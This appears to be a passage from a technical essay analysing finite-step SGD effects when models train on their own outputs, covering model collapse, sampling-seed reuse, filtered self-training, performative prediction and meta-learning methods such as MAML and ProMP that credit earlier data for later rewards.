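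This zero is the sum of two opposing effects. Suppose the model wrote a large pool of text at $\theta_0$ and has since moved a little, to $\theta$. If it keeps training on the old pool, the average update is about $-F(\theta-\theta_0)$, where $F=\mathbb E[s\,s^{\mathsf T}]$ is the Fisher information matrix. This is the frozen-data part, and it pulls the model back toward $\theta_0$. If the model instead trains on new text written at $\theta$, the samples match its current distribution. This change in the data adds the distribution part, $+F(\theta-\theta_0)$, which cancels the pull exactly.

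Suppose a model ends half its letters with "Regards" and half with "Best wishes", and a batch of 100 letters happens to contain 55 with "Regards". Training on that batch makes "Regards" slightly more common. Nothing in the next batch corrects the error, because the model now writes "Regards" more often. The log-odds of the two endings follow the same random walk as in the bandit whose arms both give a reward of 1. That walk stays near the extremes for long periods, even though there is no average push toward them.

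### Model collapse as accumulated noise

Model collapse is the loss of quality or diversity in generative models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier versions. Most of the theory covers complete refits instead of small SGD steps. In each generation, a new model is fitted to $n$ samples from the current one.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes this process as a random walk of the parameters. In its simplest example, the model is a normal distribution with variance 1, and each generation estimates the mean from $n_t$ samples drawn from the previous generation's model. Each refit adds $1/n_t$ to the variance of the estimate. With 100 samples per generation, the standard error grows from 0.1 after the first fit, which uses real data, to about 0.71 after 50 generations. If the sample size doubles each generation, the variance never exceeds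 $2/n$, where $n$ is the size of the real dataset. More generally, the paper shows that unbiased estimates stay accurate if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of generations. Biased estimates can require faster growth.

Their second example estimates the variance of the normal distribution and keeps the mean fixed. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, so the variance averaged over runs never changes. But they prove that in almost every run the variance eventually falls to zero. The mean squared error of the variance estimate also grows without limit.

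These results are compatible because the average includes a few runs with enormous variance. With 100 samples per generation, the logarithm of the random factor averages about −0.01, so after 500 generations the median variance is about 0.7 percent of the original. The mean squared error, however, is about 20,000 times the original variance squared. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports similar cases, in which the average risk diverges even though the parameters almost surely converge. It argues that the behavior of individual runs is more informative than the average.

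The shrinkage also depends on the update rule. If SGD takes small steps on the logarithm of the variance instead of refitting the variance, a sample $z$ standard deviations from the mean changes the log-variance by $\tfrac h2(z^2-1)$. This change averages to zero, so the log-variance fluctuates but does not decline on average. The collapse in the refitting example is therefore not a general consequence of an SGD preference for small updates.

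*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) gives a short proof that a model collapses to a single text if it reproduces the frequencies in its samples. The expected frequency of any text in the next generation equals its current frequency. This makes the frequency a martingale, and a bounded martingale must converge. Resampling keeps changing the frequencies unless only one text remains, so they can converge only to that state.

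Which text survives is random. In the letter example, "Regards" takes over in half of runs, and an ending that starts in 20 percent of letters takes over in 20 percent of runs. With 100 letters per generation, the chance that two letters have different endings halves about every 69 generations on average.

The surviving text has probability 1, so its score is zero and further training on it does not change the model. Training reached this point even though the expected update was zero throughout. Borkar also shows that any steady supply of outside data prevents this collapse. The model's distribution then keeps fluctuating, and its long-run average equals the outside distribution.

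### When the random draws repeat

All of this assumes that each generation uses new randomness. Liu and Han (2026) found a common way for this to fail in *Break Step*. They generated text with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM assigns every possible token a random number and picks the one with the largest ratio of probability to random number. Supplying a seed fixes these numbers, so if a user supplies one seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at any given position.

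Liu and Han give $e^{-x(1-p)/p}$ as the chance that a token with probability $p$ and random number $x$ wins. A token with probability 0.1 and a low random number of 0.05 wins about 64 percent of the time. If fine-tuning raises its probability to 0.64 and the next generation uses the same random number, the token wins about 97 percent of the time. With a new random number, its expected share would stay at 64 percent.

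The experiment covered three generations of self-training under four seed rules. The table gives the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique in the last generation's text. That fraction started at 0.98 or higher in every run.

| Same draws across the batch | Same draws in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
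| No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Fast loss of diversity required both kinds of repetition. This is similar to reusing a batch in reinforcement learning, except that each generation produces new text from the same randomness. When each text had its own seed, repeating the seeds did little harm, since a token favored in one text was not favored in the others.

With independent seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly, as the random-walk theory suggests, while three became incoherent even though their diversity scores stayed high. A quality filter kept only half of the 4,200 samples and each generation restarted from the original weights, so the experiment is not a pure test of unfiltered training. But it does show that the sampling software can cause rapid collapse, so attributing such collapse to an implicit regularizer without checking the seeds would be a mistake.

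### Keeping only samples that pass a filter

Now suppose a fixed test decides which samples to keep, such as whether a program compiles. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if text $x$ passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose the trainer makes one update per fresh batch and divides the summed gradient by the number of generated samples. The average update is then

$$\mathbb E[f(x)\,s(x)]=\nabla\,\mathbb E[f(x)]=\nabla J,$$

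where $J$ is the probability that the model's text passes. This is the policy gradient with the filter as the reward and no baseline. The penalty $\tfrac h4\|\nabla J\|^2$ therefore applies, and it partly acts through the choice of texts. As in reinforcement learning, it describes how finite updates lag behind gradient flow when learning speeds up.

A small change in the code changes the objective. Trainers often divide by the number of kept samples instead. If every batch contains a fixed number of kept samples, the average update is

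$$\frac{\mathbb E[f\,s]}{\mathbb E[f]}=\frac{\nabla J}{J}=\nabla\log J.$$

This is still a gradient, but of the log of the pass rate. Suppose the model can produce only two texts, and the one that passes has probability $p$. Dividing by all samples then matches the earlier bandit trained on rewards, and dividing by kept samples matches the one trained on correct labels. If $p$ is below one half, the finite-step correction slows learning in the first case and speeds it up in the second.

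The sign changes because a kept batch contains only the passing text, whatever $p$ is, so the model effectively trains on fixed data. If several texts can pass, their proportions in the kept batch still depend on the parameters, and the distribution part reappears.

Once every sample passes the filter, filtering has no further effect and training becomes the unfiltered random walk, now among acceptable texts. If the trainer runs several epochs on each pool of kept samples before generating more, the fixed-data terms also apply within that pool, as they do in PPO.

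The policy-gradient result holds in this form only if the filter is fixed. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study a rule that keeps the fraction $\alpha$ of samples closest to a target. The cutoff moves with the model, so the pass rate is always $\alpha$ and its gradient is zero. But the average update is generally not zero, because the kept samples are closer to the target than the rest, so the pass rate can't be the objective that training follows.

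Qiao and colleagues analyze a normal distribution fitted to all the data accumulated so far, including the original real data. Earlier work had shown that this procedure preserves most of the diversity when there is no selection. For 100 samples per generation, the formula gives a long-run average of about 98 percent of the original variance. Qiao and colleagues prove that with selection, the mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, at a rate given by a power of the number of generations. The proof assumes that the model starts close enough to the target.

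Selection can reduce diversity without any finite-step effect. For instance, if the reward for a sample $x$ is $-(x-u)^2$, where $u$ is the target, a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ has the expected reward

$$J=-(\mu-u)^2-\sigma^2.$$

Lower variance directly increases the reward, so even vanishingly small steps would make the text less varied. When a model trained on its own filtered text converges on a narrow range of outputs, the usual cause is the filter's reward.

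### When the model writes the prompts but not the answers

Suppose the model writes practice questions, a stronger model or a person supplies the correct answers, and the loss covers only the answer tokens. The model's parameters influence which questions it trains on, but no update directly rewards the model for writing one question over another.

Let $s(x)$ be the score of prompt $x$, let $g(x)$ be the update direction from training on its answer, and let $G=\mathbb E[g(x)]$ be the average over prompts from the current model. After an average first step of $hG$, the next average update is approximately

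$$G+h\,\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(\nabla g)\,G\big]}_{\text{frozen-data part}}+h\,\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[g\,(s\cdot G)\big]}_{\text{distribution part}},$$

where $\nabla g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$.

The number $s\cdot G$ measures how much the first step increased the log-probability of a prompt. If training made a prompt more common, the next batch contains more of that prompt's answer updates. The distribution part is therefore a weighted sum of the vectors $g$, so it can only move the parameters in directions that answer training already moves them.

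A preference for certain prompts would look different. To make the model write more prompts whose updates align with the average, training would have to move along the prompts' scores, in the direction

$$\mathbb E\big[s\,(g\cdot G)\big].$$

The opposite direction would favor prompts with small or poorly aligned updates. This expression appears when one differentiates an explicit penalty on $\|G\|^2$, because

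$$\tfrac12\nabla\|G\|^2=\mathbb E\big[(\nabla g)^{\mathsf T}G\big]+\mathbb E\big[s\,(g\cdot G)\big].$$

In policy gradient, the two distribution terms, $g(s\cdot G)$ and $s(g\cdot G)$, are the same because $g=(R-b)s$ makes both equal to $(R-b)\,s\,(s\cdot G)$. The terms generally differ when $g$ comes from training on an answer and $s$ comes from the probability of writing a prompt.

The finite-step correction is $-\tfrac h2G'G$, while a penalty of $\tfrac h4\|G\|^2$ would contribute $-\tfrac h2(G')^{\mathsf T}G$. These agree for every $G$ only when $G'$ is symmetric. An update field defined over the whole parameter space is the gradient of some function exactly when $G'$ is symmetric everywhere.

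### An example with two prompts

In a model with one parameter, every smooth update field is the gradient of some function, so an example of a non-gradient field needs at least two parameters. Suppose a model with parameters $a$ and $b$ generates prompt A with probability $p=\text{sigmoid}(a)$ and prompt B otherwise. It answers B perfectly, but on A it makes an error of size $b$, with loss $b^2/2$.

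A step on A changes $b$ to $b-hb$ and leaves $a$ alone. A step on B changes neither. The average update is therefore

$$G=(0,\,-pb),$$

with the entry for $a$ first. Prompt A is the only one that produces updates, so a preference for small updates would lower $a$. But plain SGD never changes $a$. This is true for every step size and every sequence of samples, so there is no higher-order effect to look for.

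The derivatives show why the stock-reply example behaved differently. Raising $a$ increases the size of the average update to $b$, at a rate of 0.25 when $a=0$ and $b=1$. But the update to $a$ is always zero, so changing $b$ has no effect on it. In policy gradient, the two effects would have to be equal.

An explicit penalty does change $a$. Adding $\tfrac\lambda2\|G\|^2=\tfrac\lambda2p^2b^2$ to the objective pushes $a$ at the rate

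$$-\lambda p^2(1-p)b^2,$$

which is −0.0125 at $a=0$, $b=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$. The table compares this with plain SGD and with a method that minimizes the expected loss $pb^2/2$ over both parameters. All rates are for $a=0$ and $b=1$, and one SGD step multiplies them by $h$.

| Training rule | Average push on $a$ | Average push on $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD on the answers | 0 | −0.5 |
| The same with the explicit penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | −0.0125 | −0.525 |
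| Gradient of the expected loss, including the choice of prompt | −0.125 | −0.5 |

The last method avoids A because the model does badly on it, whereas the explicit penalty avoids A because A produces updates. With plain SGD, the model keeps writing A half the time until it has learned the answer.

Even the explicit penalty has little effect here, because the error soon disappears. If small steps continue until $b$ reaches zero, the penalty lowers $a$ by about 0.012 in total, and the probability of A falls only from 0.5 to about 0.497. Suppose instead that the answers to A contain random errors with variance 1, and the trainer penalizes the squared length of each example's update rather than the squared length of the average update. The penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\mathbb E\|g\|^2$ then still pushes $a$ at a rate of −0.0125 when $b=0$, and the push persists with further training. Plain SGD leaves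 $a$ unchanged in this case too.

Rosca and Deisenroth describe a similar separation in two-player games, where each player updates its own parameters to lower its own loss. Each player's finite-step correction has a self term, which reduces the gradient of that player's loss with respect to its own parameters, and an interaction term, which depends on the other player's update. In the prompt example, $a$ can be treated as a player with no loss, so its self and interaction terms are both zero. The self term for $b$ speeds up $b$'s correction by 2.5 percent at $h=0.1$ and $p=0.5$, but it can't reduce the gradient of $b$'s loss by changing $a$.

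### What shared parameters change

A real language model uses the same weights to write questions and to answer them. Training on an answer can therefore change which questions the model writes next. To include this in the example, suppose that each update on A also changes $a$ by $k$ times the size of the correction to $b$:

$$g(A)=(kb,\,-b).$$

Practicing A makes the model write it more often if $k$ is positive and less often if $k$ is negative. Both signs seem possible. For example, learning the answer might make the whole topic more likely to appear in the model's writing, or it might shift the model toward other topics.

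With $k=0.1$, $a=0$ and $b=1$, the average push on $a$ is +0.05. This is an ordinary side effect of training on answers and occurs even with vanishingly small steps. At $h=0.1$, the distribution part of the finite-step correction contributes −0.0000625, which is 800 times smaller in magnitude. The frozen-data part contributes +0.00125, which is 20 times larger in magnitude than the distribution part.

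SGD now has a small effect that matches part of what a preference for prompts that produce small updates would do. At the strength of the usual implicit penalty, such a preference would contribute about −0.0063 through the prompt distribution, and SGD produces about 1 percent of that. In this example the fraction is $k^2/(1+k^2)$, so it depends on how strongly answer training affects the choice of prompts, but not on the direction of that effect.

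The overlap would be complete if each prompt's answer update were that prompt's score times a multiplier that did not depend on the parameters. The multiplier would then be the reward, and training would be policy gradient. There is no obvious reason to expect this of answer training, but it could hold approximately for some weights.

It also matters whether the loss includes the prompt tokens. If it does, every update moves the parameters along $s(x)$ too, as in unfiltered self-training. This movement adds noise to $a$ in the original example, but its average is zero. Keeping only some of the prompts changes that average, because training then makes the model more likely to write prompts that pass the filter.

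### Data that reacts to the model

The prompt case also fits the framework of performative prediction, which the biased coin illustrated earlier. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk as the model's average loss on the data that the model itself produces:

$$V(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the data distribution that results from using parameters $\theta$. A model is performatively optimal if it minimizes $V$. It is performatively stable if, on the data it produces, no other model has a lower loss, so retraining on that data would not change it.

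*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) splits the gradient of $V$ into two parts, one from the change in the loss with the data held fixed and one from the change in the data. Ordinary retraining uses only the first part. This splits the gradient itself, whereas the frozen-data and distribution parts split the change in the average update from one step to the next. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) uses the second kind of split in a proof, bounding the two changes separately to show that the performative risk is smooth.

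As with the coin, retraining misses the optimum in an example by Izzo and colleagues. The loss is $z\theta$, and the data $z$ have mean $a_1\theta+a_0$. With $a_1=1$ and $a_0=0.5$, the performative risk is $\theta^2+0.5\theta$, which has its minimum of −0.0625 at $\theta=-0.25$. But retraining with small gradient steps stops where the mean of $z$ is zero, at $\theta=-0.5$, which is twice the optimal value and has a risk of 0. Izzo and colleagues' algorithm, PerfGD, uses changes in the data over recent versions of the model to estimate the part of the gradient that retraining omits.

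Including the missing part isn't always desirable. If a model trains on all of its own text with the log-likelihood loss, the performative risk is the average of $-\log P_\theta(x)$ over that text. This is the model's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its text is. Ordinary training on fresh samples has an average update of zero, but minimizing the performative risk would directly make the text more predictable. In the letter example, if "Regards" has probability 0.8, each such minimization step would raise its log-odds by about $0.22h$.

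*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) studies two ways to retrain with SGD. Greedy deployment puts the new model to use after every update, so each sample comes from the latest version. Lazy deployment makes several updates before the new model can affect the data. The paper describes both as similar to policy gradient, but the resemblance is limited in the prompt example because greedy deployment has no score term to change which prompts the model writes.

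"Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction" proves that greedy deployment, which deploys the model after every update, reaches a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex enough relative to how sensitive the data are to the parameters. If that sensitivity exceeds a sharp threshold, even exact gradient descent can fail to converge. In the paper's experiments, greedy deployment generally worked better when the feedback was weak, and lazy deployment, which makes several updates between deployments, worked better when it was strong.

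*Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) extends the theory to nonconvex losses, such as those of neural networks. It shows that greedy SGD approaches a point where the average update on the model's own data is small, up to an error that grows with the gradient noise and the data's sensitivity to the model. This does not mean that SGD is biased toward data that produces small updates, because training slows down wherever the average update approaches zero, including at the intended solution.

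### Finite steps can keep updates larger

Li and Wai also point out that the average update in greedy retraining need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, the loss is $\tfrac12\|\theta-z\|^2$ and the data are normally distributed with mean $A\theta$, where $A$ is a matrix. The average update is then $G=(A-I)\theta$, which is not a gradient when $A$ is asymmetric.

In this example, the finite-step correction $-\tfrac h2G'G$ can make the average update $G$ larger. The correction changes $\|G\|^2$ at the rate $-h\,G^{\mathsf T}(G')^2G$, which can be positive when $G'$ is not symmetric. In the usual case of a gradient field, $G'$ is symmetric and the rate is $-h\|G'G\|^2$, so the correction never makes the average update larger.

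Suppose $\theta$ has two coordinates, and $A$ rotates it by 60 degrees and shrinks it to 0.9 of its length. The data then respond weakly enough to meet Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' condition for convergence. The table shows the size of the average update, as a percentage of its initial size, after 100 steps with $h=0.1$, or after the same total time for the smooth flows.

| Procedure | Remaining size of average update |
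|---|---|
| Gradient descent with finite steps | 0.49% |
| Smooth flow along $G$ | 0.41% |
| The same flow with a penalty of $\tfrac h4\|G\|^2$ | 0.26% |

All three approach the stable model, but the finite steps leave larger updates than the smooth flow does. A gradient-norm penalty would have made them smaller. The rotating data are artificial, and nothing suggests that self-written prompts usually behave this way. But the example shows that finite steps do not always favor small updates when a model influences its own data.

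### Another update without a loss

Semi-gradient Q-learning is a familiar example of this kind of update field in reinforcement learning. The target for one action's estimated reward depends on other estimates from the same model. The semi-gradient method treats this target as fixed when it computes the update, so it omits the target's derivative with respect to the parameters, just as answer-only training omits the derivative of the prompt distribution.

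Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) show in *Probing Implicit Bias in Semi-gradient Q-learning* that this omission can determine which solution training reaches. In a two-parameter problem, they found two solutions that both minimized the error between estimates and targets. Training with the full gradient for 25,000 steps reached one of them. When they switched to the semi-gradient method, the parameters left that solution, passed through a region of higher error and settled at the other. A two-layer network with 100 neurons behaved similarly.

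To explain this, Yin and colleagues construct an effective landscape from the long-run distribution of a noisy version of the update. The solution that training moves away from is a minimum of the original error but a saddle point of the effective landscape, stable in some directions and unstable in others. This instability comes from the average update, so it would remain with much smaller steps. Therefore, when training omits part of a derivative, consistently reaching one solution rather than another does not by itself show that finite steps are the cause.

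## How does this differ from deliberately optimizing through future updates?

Answer-only training and semi-gradient Q-learning both leave out part of a derivative. Some meta-reinforcement learning methods instead add a derivative that ordinary training lacks, which accounts for how the current parameters affect the next update. These methods therefore directly train a model to collect useful data. Their objective contains the same squared gradient norm as the implicit regularizer, but with the opposite sign and a larger coefficient.

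### Training for the reward after an update

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, the best-known of these methods. MAML optimizes the initial parameters so that they suit a new task after one or a few gradient steps.

In reinforcement learning, each round of MAML starts by randomly sampling tasks, such as several mazes. In each task, the current policy collects trajectories, and a policy-gradient step on them produces adapted parameters. The adapted policy then collects new trajectories. Finally, MAML updates the initial parameters to increase the adapted policies' reward and discards the adapted parameters.

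For a single task and one exact update with step size $\alpha$, the objective is

$$J\big(\theta+\alpha\nabla J(\theta)\big)\approx J(\theta)+\alpha\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 .$$

Finn and colleagues describe their method as maximizing the sensitivity of a new task's loss to the parameters, and the second term measures that sensitivity. Ordinary policy-gradient training with step size $h$ instead follows the gradient of $J-\tfrac h4\|\nabla J\|^2$. The lookahead objective therefore rewards large gradients, while ordinary finite steps penalize them relative to gradient flow.

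In the two-armed bandit at $p=0.2$, the first two derivatives of $J$ are 0.16 and 0.096. With $\alpha=h=0.1$, the two extra terms push the log-odds of the better arm at the rates

$$2\alpha J'J''\approx+0.00307\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\tfrac h2J'J''\approx-0.000768 .$$

The first speeds up learning by about 1.9 percent, and the second slows it by about 0.5 percent. (The first figure comes from the expansion. Differentiating the lookahead objective exactly gives 0.00309.)

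The lookahead term is four times as large because it has two equal sources. Its full gradient is

$$\big(I+\alpha\nabla^2J(\theta)\big)\,\nabla J\big(\theta+\alpha\nabla J(\theta)\big).$$

The vector on the right is the ordinary policy gradient evaluated one step ahead, at the adapted parameters. The matrix on the left is there because the initial parameters also determine the update itself. To first order, each factor adds $\alpha\nabla^2J\,\nabla J$. An ordinary finite step instead uses a gradient that is on average half a step behind.

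Only the matrix can assign credit to the data behind the update. Finn and colleagues also describe a version of MAML that takes less computation because it drops the second derivatives, and Reptile doesn't compute them either. Both methods can still find parameters that adapt quickly, but neither assigns credit for the later reward to the earlier choice of data.

### When rewards are tied

In the stock-reply example, consider the earlier tie, where the model attempts half the problems and half its attempts succeed. There, a lookahead objective with $\alpha=0.1$ pushes the log-odds of attempting up at a rate of 0.00156, whereas the finite-step correction in ordinary training was −0.00039.

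Half of the 0.00156 arises because attempts are slightly better than the stock reply once the update has improved them. The other half arises because a policy that attempts more often gets a larger update. This second half is an incentive to produce training data that improves the policy, and it can outweigh a small loss of current reward. With these numbers, the lookahead objective favors attempting when the success rate is above about 49.4 percent. With $\alpha=1$, the threshold falls to about 44 percent.

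The lookahead objective favors learning only when it increases the reward after the update. If attempts could never improve, the reward would be one half before and after any update, and the objective would be flat.

With several tasks, the two signs can lead to different policies. Suppose half of the tasks are bandits in which the first arm gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, and the other half have the rewards reversed. The policy doesn't receive the task type as input, so its average reward is one half for every $p$. One update on the current task raises the average reward most when the policy starts at $p=0.5$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the average reward after the update is 0.50625 from $p=0.5$, 0.50256 from $p=0.2$ and 0.50001 from $p=0.01$. The lookahead objective therefore moves the initial policy toward $p=0.5$.

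Ordinary training on these tasks has no such pull. If it draws a task at random for each exact update, the average change is zero. If it alternates between the two kinds of task, the per-batch penalty from fixed-data theory applies with tasks in place of batches, and the policy drifts away from 0.5. At $p=0.2$ and $h=0.1$, each pair of updates lowers the log-odds by about 0.00015. The drift ends near $p=0$ or $p=1$, where updates are tiny and the policy can barely learn the task on which its payoff is now low.

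### Credit for the data collected before the update

Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *ProMP*, separate the MAML gradient into two parts. The first makes trajectories that earned a high reward after the update more likely, holding the earlier sample fixed. The second changes which trajectories the policy samples before the update. For a trajectory $\tau$ before the update and $\tau'$ after it, the second part is

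$$\alpha\,s(\tau)\,\Big[R(\tau)\,s(\tau)\cdot R(\tau')\,s'(\tau')\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the score under the adapted policy. The bracket is a single number, the inner product of the earlier trajectory's contribution to the update and the later trajectory's policy gradient. When it is positive, the initial policy becomes more likely to produce $\tau$.

This is an ordinary policy gradient with an unusual reward, in which $\tau$'s own return counts only through the update that $\tau$ causes. In ordinary training, the distribution part of the finite-step correction also used an alignment as its reward, but multiplied by $-\tfrac h2$ instead of $+\alpha$. Rothfuss and colleagues note that the inner product grows with the reward after the update, the size of the adaptation step and the agreement between the two gradients.

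The objective in the MAML paper includes an incentive to collect useful data, but the original code left it out because of the differentiation mistake described earlier. In the bandit at $p=0.2$ without a baseline, the mistake changes the push through the matrix from about +0.0015 to −0.0005.

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, restored the missing credit by a simpler route. Their method, E-MAML, treats the update as a random outcome of the trajectories that the initial policy happened to sample. Applying the REINFORCE derivation to both rounds of sampling adds the term

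$$R(\tau')\,s(\tau).$$

The reward after the update reinforces the trajectories sampled before it. Stadie and colleagues point out that the initial policy can therefore gather whatever data best informs the update, without having to earn a high reward itself. They originally expected this to encourage exploration, but they say it is an open question whether that interpretation is valid.

To first order in $\alpha$, the E-MAML term and the inner product have the same average. The expected reward after the update is approximately $J(\theta)$ plus $\alpha$ times the alignment between the sampled update and the true gradient. Multiplying $J(\theta)$ by the score gives zero on average, which leaves the alignment term. The E-MAML term is noisier because $R(\tau')$ mostly reflects how good the policy already was, which makes the small change due to the update hard to detect.

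In the bandit, suppose the policy makes one pull before the update and one after it, with $p=0.2$, $\alpha=0.1$ and no baseline. Both estimates then average about 0.0021, but the standard deviation is about 0.18 for the E-MAML term and about 0.010 for the inner product. Subtracting the average reward from $R(\tau')$ lowers E-MAML's standard deviation only to 0.16. With several trajectories before the update, E-MAML also gives them all the same credit, regardless of which one made the update useful.

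### What the restored credit did in experiments

Stadie and colleagues built a test environment called Krazy World, a grid with eight types of tile. Some tiles give points, some kill the agent, and others block its path until it finds a key. The colors and controls can change from one task to the next, so an agent has to find out what each tile does before it can score well. Each round of training used 32 environments, and the researchers tested the agents on 64 others.

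MAML and E-MAML got one policy-gradient update in each test environment. Two other agents, RL² and E-RL², got three exploratory episodes and adapted through a recurrent network's memory instead of a gradient update. Unlike RL², E-RL² ignores the reward from exploratory episodes during training, so exploration helps only if it raises the reward in later episodes.

On Krazy World, E-MAML improved fastest over the first 10 million time steps. E-RL² overtook it at about 14 million and had the best final score. MAML ended at about the same level as E-MAML but took much longer to get there. RL² did poorly, and the researchers saw it repeatedly find one goal and then stop exploring. E-MAML also visited the largest share of tile types at test time, which is consistent with the extra term encouraging an agent to gather information.

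The second environment consisted of mazes on a 20-by-20 grid. MAML typically learned only to avoid hitting walls, while E-MAML occasionally solved a maze. Both recurrent agents did better, possibly because memory matters more in a maze, and E-RL² solved many of the mazes.

These results suggest that credit for earlier data speeds up learning, but they don't show a large effect on final performance. On Krazy World, MAML eventually reached a similar score without that credit.

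Rothfuss and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a change in data collection. They placed an agent in a square with a reward near one of its four corners, a different corner in each task. The agent got no signal until it came close enough to the reward, and it could update three times. The MAML agent did not learn to search and failed the task. The E-MAML agent took long, random paths and slightly missed the target after adapting. An agent trained with a version of the inner-product credit visited all four corners in a consistent pattern, then went to the right one.

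But that credit is hard to estimate accurately. Foerster and colleagues' DiCE estimator gives correct second derivatives on average, but it is noisy because it multiplies probability ratios along the whole trajectory. To reduce the noise, Rothfuss and colleagues proposed the low-variance curvature (LVC) estimator, which drops the interaction terms between actions at different times. This amounts to assuming that a small change in the parameters does not alter which states the policy visits. An action then gets credit for its own contribution to the update but not for leading to states where later actions contribute more.

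To compare the estimators, they trained simulated robots to adapt to changes such as a new running direction or different friction. They used the same plain policy-gradient rule for the outer updates in every case.

| Estimator | Credit for data before the update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original MAML code | None | About the same as E-MAML |
| E-MAML | The later reward, shared by all earlier trajectories | About the same as MAML |
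| DiCE | Complete and correct on average | Slowest learning |
| LVC | Complete except for the interaction terms | Best |

The correct estimator thus did worse than code that omitted the credit. Rothfuss and colleagues measured the relative standard deviation of the gradient in three environments and found that it was on average 60 percent higher for DiCE than for LVC. DiCE did not work well even with 800 trajectories before the update (40 tasks per round, with 20 trajectories per task). Training with LVC was unstable in one environment, probably because of the terms LVC leaves out.

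The full method, ProMP, combines this kind of estimate with PPO's limits on how far the policy can move. It outperformed MAML and E-MAML in all six environments of the main comparison. However, those two methods also used an older outer optimizer, so the table is better evidence about credit for data than this comparison is. Each curve averages at least three random seeds, which is few for reinforcement learning.

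Most of these robot tasks also provide little evidence about deliberate data collection. The robot's reward depends on its speed at every moment, so almost any movement reveals which direction is rewarded. Stadie and colleagues dismiss one of the robots, the half-cheetah, as a weak benchmark because an agent can learn the task in a few gradient steps from a random start. LVC's advantage on such tasks may come mostly from less noisy gradients, whereas the corner experiment required the agent to search.

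MAML multiplies an estimate of the second derivatives by an estimate of the later gradient. Tang and colleagues point out that this product can be biased even if both estimates are correct on average, because they partly depend on the same samples. This is a further problem for every estimator in the table.

### A separate policy for collecting data

MAML uses one policy both to explore and to perform the task, which can be a poor compromise. If the goal lies somewhere on a semicircle, the agent does best to travel along the whole arc on its first attempt and go straight to the goal on later ones. One small gradient step can't turn the first behavior into the second.

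*MAME* therefore trains a separate exploration policy alongside the task policy, which performs the task. The exploration policy's trajectories train a network to predict something about the task, such as the reward or the expected return, and this changes some parameters that the network shares with the task policy. The exploration policy's only reward is credit for how much these changes raise the task policy's reward, so it learns only to supply useful data. Applying DiCE directly to this credit again gave noisy gradients and unstable training, so the method subtracts a learned baseline and uses PPO's limited updates.

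The two-prompt example lacked this kind of credit. There, the model wrote prompt A half the time, made an error of size 1 on it and learned nothing from prompt B.

Suppose we add an outer objective equal to half the squared error on A after one average training step of size 0.1. That step reduces the error from 1 to 0.95, and writing A more often would reduce it further. Gradient descent on the outer objective therefore raises the log-odds of A at a rate of about 0.024, whereas the explicit gradient penalty from the same example lowered them at a rate of 0.0125. So a lookahead objective makes the model write the prompt it can learn from more often, an explicit gradient penalty makes it write that prompt less often, and plain SGD does neither.

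### Where the incentive comes from

A strong incentive to shape one's own training data requires a reward that comes after an update and a way to trace that reward back to the sampling done before the update. MAML's original code had the later reward but did not trace it back, and the corner experiment shows the difference this makes in practice. Ordinary SGD has neither, and its finite-step correction involves no comparison between the results of training on different data.

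The two effects can coexist, because the outer updates of a meta-learning method also have a finite size. Rothfuss and colleagues used an inner step size of 0.01 and an outer step size of 0.001 in their plain policy-gradient comparison. For a single task and plain gradient steps in both loops, the lookahead term would then be 40 times as large as the implicit penalty from the outer steps.

This incentive can arise even if nobody writes second derivatives into the training program. Rothfuss and colleagues describe E-MAML as standard reinforcement learning that treats the update as part of the environment's unknown dynamics. The incentive could also arise without any plan to do meta-learning. Suppose developers update an agent's weights partway through a long task, using data from the first half, and then reinforce its actions in the first half according to the reward for the whole task. Actions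 that led to a helpful update would become more likely. Selection among whole learners, as in population-based training, can favor the same kind of actions without any gradient.

This accidental version would be as noisy as E-MAML. In the bandit with a step size of 0.1, it takes roughly 7,700 pairs of trajectories before the average credit for useful data is as large as its standard error. Training would usually detect a difference in immediate reward between the two halves of the task much more easily.

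## How large is the effect in practice, and how could it be measured?

For plain SGD on an exact policy gradient, the finite-step correction is half the change in the gradient over one step. If the average gradient changes by 2 percent between one update and the next, the correction is about 1 percent of the update.

Along a direction where the objective has curvature $\lambda$, the correction is a fraction $h\lambda/2$ of the gradient, or 0.5 percent at $h\lambda=0.01$ and 5 percent at $h\lambda=0.1$. At $h\lambda=2$, the edge of stability, it would equal the gradient, but the expansion fails well before that point. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that large networks often cross this threshold without becoming unstable, and *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that the loss there oscillates from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. So the correction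 can be tiny in most directions and impossible to calculate from this formula in the sharpest ones.

### Estimating the size from behavior

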